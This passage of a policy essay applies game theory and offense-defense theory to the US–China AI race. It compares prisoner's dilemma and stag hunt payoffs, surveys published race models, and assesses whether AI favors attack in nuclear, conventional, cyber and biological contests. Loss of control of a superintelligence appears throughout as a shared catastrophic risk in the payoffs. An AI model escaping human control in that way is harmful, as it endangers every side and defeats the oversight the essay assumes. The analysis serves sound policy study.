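The fifth premise of the sample argument is that we must build as fast as we can. For this to follow from rivalry alone, building must be the better choice whatever the rival does. People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma are claiming that this is true for each side, even though both sides would prefer mutual restraint to both building. A race has four possible outcomes: both sides build, neither does, only we do, or only they do. A reader can test the claim by writing down how each side ranks all four.

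### The railway to Seistan

In March 1903, W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum for Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain and Russia could each build one. Jervis reproduces Nicholson's analysis, which compares three cases.

| | Russia builds | Russia does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain builds** | The railways cancel out, and Britain has spent a good deal of money | Britain gains a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost |
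| **Britain does not build** | Russia gains a considerable offensive advantage at considerable cost | Not mentioned |

Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. If both Britain and Russia did, Britain would be poorer but no less safe, whereas if only Russia did, Britain would be "much worse off". Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the case in which neither side builds, which strongly biased the analysis.

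By Nicholson's own reasoning, the missing case is better for Britain than the one in which both build, because Britain would be equally safe and would keep its money. Russia might have built anyway, so Britain was not necessarily wrong to go ahead. But with that case missing, nobody reading the memorandum had a reason to ask what it would take for Russia to hold back too. (Nicholson also called the same railway defensive in British hands and offensive in Russian ones, an example of the blindness Butterfield described.)

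"If we don't build it, then they will" leaves out the possibility that an agreement could stop both sides from building, and a calculation can leave it out less visibly. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine an American government that is 90 percent sure it could control a superintelligence. The government sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control. It decides to build because building carries a 10 percent chance of disaster and holding back carries 20 percent. But the 20 percent is a guess about what China would do, and American policy can affect it. If an agreement reduced it to 5 percent, the same arithmetic would favor holding back.

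### Two games with one difference

Jervis compares two games. He takes the stag hunt from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of men can trap a stag and eat well if each stays at his post, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, which he likes less than stag, the others get nothing. Translated into arms, the two games rank the outcomes for one side like this:

| Outcome for us | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
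|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | Second best | Best |
| Only we build | Best | Second best |
| Both build | Third | Third |
| Only they build | Worst | Worst |

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the first game with invented numbers for nuclear weapons. Building them costs a country 1, and if its rival has none, the country can take 2 from the rival. A country that builds alone therefore gains 1, and its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1. Whatever the rival does, a country is better off by 1 if it builds.

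The games differ only in their first two rows, but this determines whether trust can sustain cooperation. If two countries play a prisoner's dilemma once, each gains by breaking an agreement even if it is certain the other will keep it. In a stag hunt, a country that is sure its rival will cooperate has no reason to cheat. Jervis writes that players in a prisoner's dilemma have both offensive and defensive reasons to defect, while a stag hunter defects only out of fear. A prisoner's dilemma becomes more like a stag hunt if the countries expect to play it indefinitely, because a country that cheats today then loses later cooperation.

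Cooperation can still fail in a stag hunt. One hunter may misunderstand the situation, be unable to resist chasing a rabbit, or suspect that another hunter is unreliable. If he voices that suspicion, the others become more likely to leave. States also face the problem that a government cannot bind its successors, and a rival that is content today may not be in ten years.

Two AI executives have described their preferences much as a player in a stag hunt would. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange and models two firms that each prefer to stop only if the other stops. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same in public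 and then race ahead while the others paused, so the answers are only weak evidence that the executives have stag hunt preferences.

### The price of holding back alone

Jervis thinks the strongest force behind the security dilemma is the fear of being the only one to hold back. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today may leave the stag hunt to chase a rabbit even if he trusts his companions, while a well-fed one can wait and see what they do. States that can survive some losses can also wait, and Jervis quotes Adam Smith's remark that there is "a great deal of ruin in a nation". After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because it was an island with stable politics and could stop an aggressor after he had shown his intentions. Austria had strong neighbors on all sides and could not safely wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in their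 affairs, which made them less secure.

American officials and scientists had this disagreement over the hydrogen bomb, which they called "the super". Opponents of a crash program thought the American margin of safety was large enough that the country would not be in danger even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Advocates replied that if the Russians had the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two sides could have agreed completely about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about the program, because they differed on how much danger the United States would face if it held back alone.

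The third premise of the sample argument, that falling behind would be intolerable, is the advocates' claim about AI. There is some evidence against it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower loses that source and takes twelve months to catch up instead of six. The numbers come from a scenario and are not estimates of China's position. In the same model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. But Chinese companies that learn heavily from American models are in the position Gan describes, so the United States would lose less by pausing than the size of its lead suggests.

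Governments can also reduce what people lose by cooperating when others don't. Jervis's example is a plan to keep white Rhodesians from fleeing the country. Most were willing to stay if the others did, but if many were going to leave, each wanted to go early, while property still sold. A guarantee of fair payment for those who left later would have made people more likely to stay.

### The AI race in numbers

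*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* applies this method to superintelligence. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1 to each side and losing it −1. If the winner loses control of its AI, both sides suffer, and each gets −9. If neither builds, nothing changes and each gets 0. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Let q be the chance that the winner loses control. Then our four payoffs are:

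- **Neither builds:** 0.
- **Only we build:** we win with probability 1 − q and lose control with probability q, so the payoff is (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−9) = 1 − 10q.
- **Only they build:** (1 − q) × (−1) + q × (−9) = −1 − 8q.
- **Both build:** the average of the last two, which is −9q. The equal chances of winning and losing cancel out and only the shared danger is left.

| Our payoff | Formula | If q = 5% | If q = 20% |
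|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only we build | 1 − 10q | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both build | −9q | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only they build | −1 − 8q | −1.4 | −2.6 |

The advocates of racing are right that if the other side builds, we should build too. Our payoff is 1 − q higher when both build than when we alone hold back, and 1 − q is positive unless disaster is certain.

If the other side holds back, building is better only if 1 − 10q is more than 0, so q must be below 10 percent. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. In general, the threshold is the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from loss of control, which here is 1 ÷ (1 + 9). If loss of control is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1 percent.

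The essay is a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that nuclear deterrence is a false model for AGI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but people who worry about AI safety think that building an AGI and "firing" it are the same act. If a rival secretly builds one that works, it is too late to retaliate. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The threshold is lower if losing control would be worse than winning would be good.

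Ash's fear of losing does not affect the threshold, because the payoff for losing does not appear in the comparison between building alone and both holding back. But it affects how much trust a stag hunt requires. Let p be the chance that they hold back. If they do, building gets us 10q − 1 less than holding back. If they don't, holding back gets us 1 − q less than building. Holding back is the better choice when p × (10q − 1) is greater than (1 − p) × (1 − q), which simplifies to p > (1 − q) ÷ 9q.

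| Chance the winner loses control (q) | Confidence we need that they will hold back |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |

Just above the threshold, restraint is hardly easier in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. At q = 11 percent, we would need to be 90 percent sure that the rival will hold back. We would also need more confidence if defeat were worse: if losing to the rival were as bad as losing control of AI, the confidence needed at q = 20 percent would rise from 44 to 80 percent. Ash is therefore right that the danger of a secret project makes restraint harder, but wrong that it rules restraint out.

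### Changing the assumptions

The essay gives a lone builder and a racer the same chance of losing control. Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the lone builder's chance being lower, because he wants the United States far enough ahead to take its time. Suppose a lone builder has a 5 percent chance of losing control and each of two racers has a 20 percent chance. Building alone is then worth 0.5, holding back while the other side builds is worth −1.4, and racing is worth −1.8. Each side would most like to be the only builder, but would rather hold back than race. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each side therefore has a reason to convince the other that it will never stop.

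In TIME in 2023, Grace described the temptation to see oneself as the careful builder. She compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might try it.

The essay also assumes that the first superintelligence settles everything, so the loser's AI is harmless even if it is badly made. This is why joining a race adds no danger in the table. If the loser's AI could also escape control, the case for building in response to a rival would be much weaker. Suppose each side's AI independently has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. When both build, the chance of at least one disaster is 36 percent, so each side's payoff is −3.24, worse than the −2.6 for holding back while the other builds. On these assumptions, holding back is best whatever the rival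 does once q, the chance that a given AI causes a disaster, exceeds about 11 percent.

The winner may not gain much either. If rivals can copy a breakthrough within months, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models, winning might be worth 0.25 and losing −0.25. The threshold would then fall below 3 percent.

Other changes help the advocates of racing. A reader of the essay objected that winning might be as good as doom is bad, because the winner could shape the whole future to fit its own values. That would raise the threshold to 50 percent. The same reader noted that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure aging has a personal reason to build it soon. This objection is serious if such people are making the decisions, but it changes the argument from "we have no choice" to "the prize is worth the risk", a claim few politicians have defended to voters.

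A side that expects to win may prefer a race to mutual restraint. If American officials put their chance of winning at 90 percent, an open race is better for them than mutual restraint whenever q is below about 8 percent. Game theorists call this situation deadlock, and a player in it faces no dilemma. President Trump's remark that the United States is leading China therefore fits poorly with the claim that rivalry forces Americans to race against their wishes.

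### What leaders believe

Leaders act on their own estimates of these numbers. If one government puts q at 2 percent and the other at 20 percent, the first will build regardless of what the other does. The second would have held back if the first had, but will now build in response. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. The Department of War memorandum treats slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, which suggests a low estimate of q.

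Executives are more worried, at least in public. Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, and Hassabis has called it "definitely non-zero". Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of loss of control in a speech. A government also needs to know how its rival weighs that risk against winning, and it can't learn that from these statements.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that leaders' perception of the risk is rising. They cite the 2023 open letters, the international AI safety summits and government safety institutes that followed, and opinion polls. Their evidence is stronger for scientists and the public than for the people who would order a pause, and much of it predates the American turn against AI regulation.

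People may also respond to their position in the race more than to the payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player game in which unsafe choices gave a player a larger immediate payoff and faster progress, but raised that player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The paper reports that falling behind drove players to make unsafe choices. In the experiment, these choices endangered only the player who made them, whereas an AI disaster would also harm the rival.

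### How the published models differ

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does. Surprisingly, knowing more about the other teams can also increase it. Every team builds in this model, so it can be used to predict how reckless a race will be but not whether the teams could agree not to hold one. Roussel and colleagues also point out that loss of control is never worse than total defeat in the model. In the worked example above, that assumption alone would put the threshold at 50 percent.

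*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, an American research organization, models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. It assumes that one of them will develop AGI. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

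Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and each point of that chance is worth A − B. If (0.5 − x) × (A − B) is greater than c, the game is the prisoner's dilemma of the report's title. Otherwise it is what they call a coordination game, which ranks outcomes as a stag hunt does. For example, if being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2 and x is 25 percent, accelerating gains a country 2. A danger that lowers each country's payoff by 1 does not stop the race, but one that lowers it by 3 makes restraint stable.

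In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier to sustain if the careful pace brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. As AGI gets closer, those interim benefits count for less, so the temptation to sprint is probably strongest near the end, when a sprint is most dangerous. The paper lists as a limitation that the second country might gain from the first one's efforts, which would weaken the case for speed.

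A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation produces the most growth, but both choose to sabotage each other. Adding destabilizing "wonder weapons", repeated play or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment. This fits the other models, in which a large shared danger makes restraint attractive.

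Katzke and Futerman reach the most hopeful result by accepting the racers' own premises. They argue that if superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, then a race invites an attack by the losing side, loss of control would threaten the state that built it, and even a successful project would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual way, gives the 2 to the cooperator, which contradicts their text.) With these payoffs, a state does better by cooperating even if it is only slightly more than 11 percent sure that its rival will cooperate. But they chose the payoffs to illustrate the game and did not base them on estimates of any risk.

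Their better argument assumes that states put survival first, as advocates of racing say the United States does. Such a state gains little by building alone, because it is already safe if its rival holds back. The greedier a state is, the more it values a solo victory and the closer it comes to a prisoner's dilemma. An American advocate who says the United States wants only security is therefore giving a reason to think it is in a stag hunt.

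Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium would serve a state's own interest. In their model, a state either pauses, which is perfectly safe, or races with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, although median forecasts of human extinction are nearer 5 percent. Depending on the cost of losing control, the size of the prize and the gap between the two states, they find four possible situations:

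- **Preemption:** both race.
- **Trust:** both prefer a mutual pause but each races if it expects the other to.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses while the laggard races.
- **Safe Harmony:** both pause, whatever the other does.

Their results depend heavily on what "pause" means. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, the situation changes from Preemption to Trust when loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and to Safe Harmony at about 8.9 times. With a cost of 9 and the same 15 percent risk, the worked example above gives a stag hunt that requires 63 percent confidence in the rival. The results differ because a state that pauses in their model still has an 18 percent chance of winning against an equal rival that races. A state that had stopped work would have no chance, so their result fits a slowdown better than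 a ban.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Because a catastrophe would hit both sides, its cost appears in both sides' payoffs and cancels out when each decides whether to deploy, so a larger catastrophe deters neither side. In the worked example, too, the gain from building when the rival builds is 1 − q, however bad loss of control would be. But the cost cancels only because the rival is going to build anyway. When the rival holds back, we can avoid the catastrophe by holding back as well, and its size matters a great deal. Tan acknowledges that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is a given. The model explains why a race is hard to stop, but it is not evidence that the two sides had to start one.

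In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies continually choose how fast to advance their technology while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk grows as the technology gets further ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is moderate, racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. When it is high, racing is no longer stable. Gan likewise finds that mutual restraint benefits both countries but that mutual racing can also sustain itself, and that each side is still tempted to cheat unless the other can detect it in time.

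| Model | What each side chooses | Does the model include a case in which neither races? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How much safety to give up | No | More teams and more enmity can increase the danger |
| Abraham and colleagues | Normal or accelerated pace | Yes, but one side always builds AGI | Prisoner's dilemma, or a stag hunt if the danger is large enough |
| Katzke and Futerman | Build or refrain | Yes | Stag hunt |
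| Roussel and colleagues | Race or pause | Yes, and a side that pauses can still win | Four situations, depending on the cost of losing control |
| Tan | When to deploy | No, the race has already begun | Shared catastrophe does not deter |
| Fudenberg and Koh | How fast to develop | Yes | Racing at low risk, restraint at high risk, either in between |

All of these models treat each side as one player with one set of payoffs. Roussel and colleagues concede that real governments contain many people playing games of their own, including politicians who have to win the next election. Grace made a related point about companies in 2023, writing that a player's payoffs can differ from society's. Most people may care little whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and money may care a great deal. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 63 percent of Americans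 said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. When an executive says that "we" would be worse off if we held back, the executive may be describing the company's payoffs rather than society's.

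## Weighing offense against defense

A real security dilemma can still be mild. In his 1978 article, Jervis finds that how much safety one state loses when another makes itself safer depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether outsiders can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. Work that grew out of these two variables is called offense-defense theory. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, ranked the article among the most influential on international relations of the previous 25 years.

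The third premise of the sample argument, that falling behind would be intolerable, depends heavily on this theory. A rival's lead in AI threatens a country's survival only if AI makes attack much easier than defense.

### What it costs to answer a rival

Offense has the advantage, in Jervis's definition, when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He separates two questions that people often run together:

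- **Cost:** how much must a state spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack? The answer mostly affects arms races.
- **Timing:** with the forces both sides already have, is it better to strike first or to wait? The answer mostly affects crises.

Offense can have the advantage by one measure and not by another. Nobody can defend a city against a large nuclear attack at a reasonable price, yet a country gains nothing by striking first if the other side's missiles would survive to retaliate.

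Suppose a rival spends $100 more on forces that could attack us, and defense costs 50 cents for each dollar of offense. We spend $50 and are as safe as before. If our new forces could also attack, the rival spends $25 to offset them, we spend another $12.50, and so on. The reactions shrink, and total spending comes to about $200, including the first $100. If defense instead costs $1.25 per dollar of offense, we spend $125, the rival responds with about $156, and each reaction is larger than the last until one side runs out of money.

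| Cost of offsetting $1 of offense | First four reactions to a $100 build-up | Total, including the first $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $50, $25, $12.50, $6.25 | $200 |
| $0.80 | $80, $64, $51.20, $40.96 | $500 |
| $0.95 | $95, $90.25, $85.74, $81.45 | $2,000 |
| $1.25 | $125, $156.25, $195.31, $244.14 | No limit |

When a state can offset a dollar of its rival's spending for less than a dollar, the two sides' total spending is the first build-up divided by one minus that cost. The total rises steeply as the cost nears a dollar, so a slight advantage for defense can still lead to a large arms race. This formula applies only if each side wants just to regain the safety it had. A state that wants superiority will spend more at every step.

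Strong defense has another consequence that matters for AI. Jervis writes that if defense is much stronger than offense, each side can be content with forces much smaller than the other's and can ignore much of what the other buys.

When leaders think offense has the advantage, they expect wars to be short and profitable for the winner. They cannot wait for clear evidence that a rival is arming, and they need to recruit allies in advance. Even a rich country cannot count on its factories, because the war may end before their products reach the army. Leaders who expect frequent wars are also quicker to read ambiguous acts as hostile.

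Geography affects the balance as much as weapons do. Oceans and mountains slow an attacker, and Russia added a similar obstacle by building its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbors', which complicated supply for any invading army.

### Telling a fort from a tank

If a state can buy forces that can defend it but cannot attack anyone, it can become safer without frightening its neighbors. In the example above, the rival would have no reason to respond to our $50, and the exchange would stop at $150. Jervis adds that peaceful states could recognize each other by what they bought, that an aggressor would give warning by buying weapons useful for attack, and that governments could agree to ban those weapons.

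Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars tried to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones and mostly failed. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at." Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive. Peaceful states may want offensive weapons, for example to retake lost ground or to help an ally. An aggressor may want forts to guard one border while attacking across another, as Hitler did.

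Jervis still thinks some weapons are clearly offensive or defensive. Fortifications and fixed guns cannot occupy another country, and weapons that depend on surprise are almost always for attack. Tanks are harder to classify. If France had used its tanks well, they might have stopped the German invasion of 1940. But France would not have needed tanks if Germany had had none, while Germany needed them to break through the French lines whether or not France had any. Asking which side would still want a weapon if the other had none is a better test than looking at the weapon itself.

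### Four worlds

Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds, and for most of them he offers a historical case and a nuclear one.

| World | What follows | Historical example | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offense has the advantage; forces look alike | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | Both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles |
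| Defense has the advantage; forces look alike | A security dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe | Most of history | Both rely on well-protected land-based missiles with one warhead each |
| Offense has the advantage; forces look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get warning | None given | Both rely on submarines, but each can find and sink the other's |
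| Defense has the advantage; forces look different | "Doubly stable" | Europe in 1900–1910, if its leaders had understood their weapons | Both rely on submarines that the other cannot find |

The land-based missiles in the second row carry one warhead each because a missile with several warheads aimed at different targets could destroy several enemy missiles on the ground. That would give the advantage back to whoever struck first.

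Europe before the First World War appears in both the best and the worst row, because its leaders misjudged their weapons. But Jervis thinks ignorance made the 1950s safer, because leaders would have felt more pressure to strike first if they had understood how vulnerable their bombers and missiles were.

### 1914, when belief and technology parted

Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, describes how European opinion came to favor attack even though the evidence favored defense. Repeating rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had all strengthened the defender, as the American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had shown. Yet every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913. Some Belgian officers even wanted their small country to attack so that other countries would not ignore it.

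The French officer Ferdinand Foch used arithmetic to argue that machine guns help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and each fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If each fires ten times a minute, the margin grows to 10,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio is still two to one, and Foch left out that the defenders would be lying in trenches while the attackers walked toward them.

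Belief in easy conquest made expansion look possible and necessary, above all in Germany. It tightened alliances, since each state thought it could not survive the defeat of a partner. It encouraged secrecy and made states fear their rivals' future growth, which gave them a motive for preventive war. It also gave them a reason to mobilize first. Van Evera argues that if leaders had recognized the power of the defense, Germany could have let Russia complete its military build-up, and the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would probably have been minor and soon forgotten.

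Jervis points out that everyone knew submarines, mines and coastal guns made it impossible to attack a fleet in its harbor. When war came, each navy prepared to defend itself while the armies rushed at each other. The same governments faced the same enemies at the same time, so different aims cannot explain why the navies and armies behaved differently.

Later historical work has weakened the German part of this account. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, knew it would almost certainly be long and bloody, and were not driven to attack by fear that their enemies would move first. Van Evera had written that his argument holds even if German aims were very aggressive, because belief in the offensive would then have fed the ambition. But this assumes the Germans expected a quick victory, which Lieber denies. Some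 of Van Evera's evidence also consists of public statements that may not reflect what leaders believed, such as the Kaiser telling departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell.

If Lieber is right, a correct view of machine guns would not have kept Germany at peace. The beliefs of French and Russian generals would still matter, but less, because they would have been reacting to a country that had already chosen war.

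### Can anyone measure the balance?

Critics also attack the theory itself. The political scientist Jack Levy argued in 1984 that scholars had used "offense-defense balance" in so many senses that the term was too vague to be useful. Some meant the ease of taking territory, others the nature of the weapons or the reward for striking first.

Experts have a poor record of judging the offense-defense balance, even when they agree on what it means. Before 1914 they expected offense to have the advantage, but the war became a stalemate in the trenches. After that war Britain and France expected defense to have the advantage, but German armor broke through in 1940. Five years after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Jervis himself could not say whether its weapons had favored offense or defense.

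Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann answered these critics in 1998. They defined the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces, assuming both sides use their forces well. Analysts can estimate that ratio for a particular pair of countries, as military planners do when they assess a possible campaign. This definition resolves the vagueness but not the problem of 1914, when leaders acted on their own beliefs about the balance rather than on what a good analyst would have told them.

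Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, doubts that even beliefs about the offense-defense balance matter much. After studying railways, the revolution in artillery and small arms, tanks and nuclear weapons, he concluded that technology sometimes favors offense or defense but that perceptions of this "have little effect on the likelihood of war." Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, reached the opposite conclusion after studying Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States. They may disagree partly because Lieber examines technology, while Van Evera's 1984 article also treats politics as part of the balance, including whether neighbors join forces against an aggressor.

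In a more recent criticism, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) accept that the balance exists but question its effects. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, a strong defensive advantage is best for both states, because a small force is enough to deter an attack. As the balance shifts toward offense, the states' welfare falls and then rises again, so they fare worst somewhere in the middle.

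Whether AI favors offense depends a good deal on the contest. These disputes therefore suggest assessing particular contests, such as a missile force against the systems that might find it, rather than AI as a whole.

### Nuclear forces

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for racing depends most on the balance between offense and defense. If the leader in superintelligence could find and disable an opponent's nuclear weapons, falling behind would be intolerable.

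James Fearon, who wrote the 1997 paper on the offense-defense balance, rejects that claim in an essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He starts from Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A country's security against invasion therefore no longer depends on the size of its economy or army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AI made one country vastly richer, it still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

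To undo this, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that left the other side nothing to retaliate with or a nearly perfect defense. The first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to succeed, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If a strike needed 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the whole strike would succeed only about 37 percent of the time. An attacker could add redundancy, but would still not know whether the failures were independent.

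Defenders also have cheap countermeasures. They can deploy decoys, cut their command systems off from outside networks, and choose random routes that no amount of intelligence can predict. If missile defenses became excellent, a country could smuggle weapons into its rival's territory or deliver them by sea. Fearon notes that Russia has been developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defenses.

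Aschenbrenner could reply that no one can say what the limits of superintelligence would be. Fearon accepts that some imaginable powers, such as mass mind control, would defeat any deterrent, but argues that racing for them would make little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with them. He also tries to identify some limits, including the laws of physics and the difficulty of predicting complex events from poor information, since better reasoning does not remove that difficulty.

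Fearon's argument is weaker in the short term. A country with AI that locates its rival's submarines might gain an advantage for the months or years the rival needed to respond, and Fearon concedes that the rush to restore a safe deterrent could itself be dangerous. He still thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely, since few leaders would see enough gain to justify the risk.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same volume, worries that a leader who mistakenly thinks a rival is about to gain the ability to launch a disarming strike may attack the rival's AI program. Van Evera made a similar point about missiles in 1984, warning that superpowers would start to behave like the Europe of 1914 if they merely believed they could disarm each other. Aschenbrenner's forecast could therefore do harm even if it is wrong, should Beijing take it as a description of American plans.

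### Conventional war

Fearon guesses that AI will favor defense on land. Attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and cheap, accurate drones will find them, and he sees no reason why AI should help the attacker's covering fire more than the defender's fire. Ukraine used drones to hold off Russian advances. But Azerbaijan had earlier used drones to help conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, so a side that adopts a weapon early can attack with it before the other side has adjusted.

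Taiwan, the most important case for the United States and China, is less reassuring. Better targeting could help China disable American ships and bases in the western Pacific at the start of an attack. Fearon calls their exposure to Chinese missiles "already a big problem". He recommends that the United States and its partners protect their missiles as nuclear powers do, by dispersing, moving and hiding them. That would be a race to build launchers and decoys, which a larger AI model would do little to replace.

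### Cyberattack and the effect of scale

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examine how the balance shifts when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks on flawed software, growing investment favors the attacker at low levels and the defender at high levels. This matters for AI because many of its uses make an existing activity easier, so both sides do far more of it.

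Suppose a program has 20 flaws that an attacker could use, and the attacker and defender each have the same independent chance of finding any given flaw. The attacker needs to find a flaw that the defender has missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number the attacker has and the defender missed | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
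| 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

As attackers and defenders both get better tools, the defender's position first gets much worse and then recovers. The danger lies in the middle of this process, and nobody knows how far along most of the world's software is.

The table also assumes that a defender who finds a flaw has fixed it, but a case from 2026 shows the risk of attack before fixes are in place. In October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web (October 2026) reported in "PHP rushes out emergency patches...". Word had leaked early, and according to TechTarget (December 2026), in "PHP2Shell postmortem", the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to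 their sites because they feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK (October 2026), in "PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive", found no reports of mass exploitation, so the defenders seem to have succeeded, though with some disruption.

Rushed patching also causes problems. The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence blamed an outage at the National Security Agency on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found ("Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...", November 2026).

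Developers can help defenders by giving them new models first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, so that they could secure their software. About two months later it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI judged in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. This is a problem for defenders, who mostly need to find and fix flaws, while an attacker needs to exploit only one.

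Advocates of racing can fairly say that this head start existed because the leading developer was careful and ahead of its rivals. But defenders benefit from the time between their first access and everyone else's. A developer lengthens that time more by delaying general release than by starting on the next model sooner, provided no rival reaches the same ability in the meantime.

Fearon expects that fear of hidden intrusions between states will make commanders less sure that any complicated operation will work, which might discourage attacks. If only one side could find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling the other side's systems, it could gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while. He does not know whether that is realistic.

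### Biology

Offense has the clearest advantage with pathogens, but Fearon worries less about governments using them than about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents. A government that released a pathogen would have to fear retaliation and keep its own people from catching the disease. He thinks that if AI let anyone design a deadly and highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

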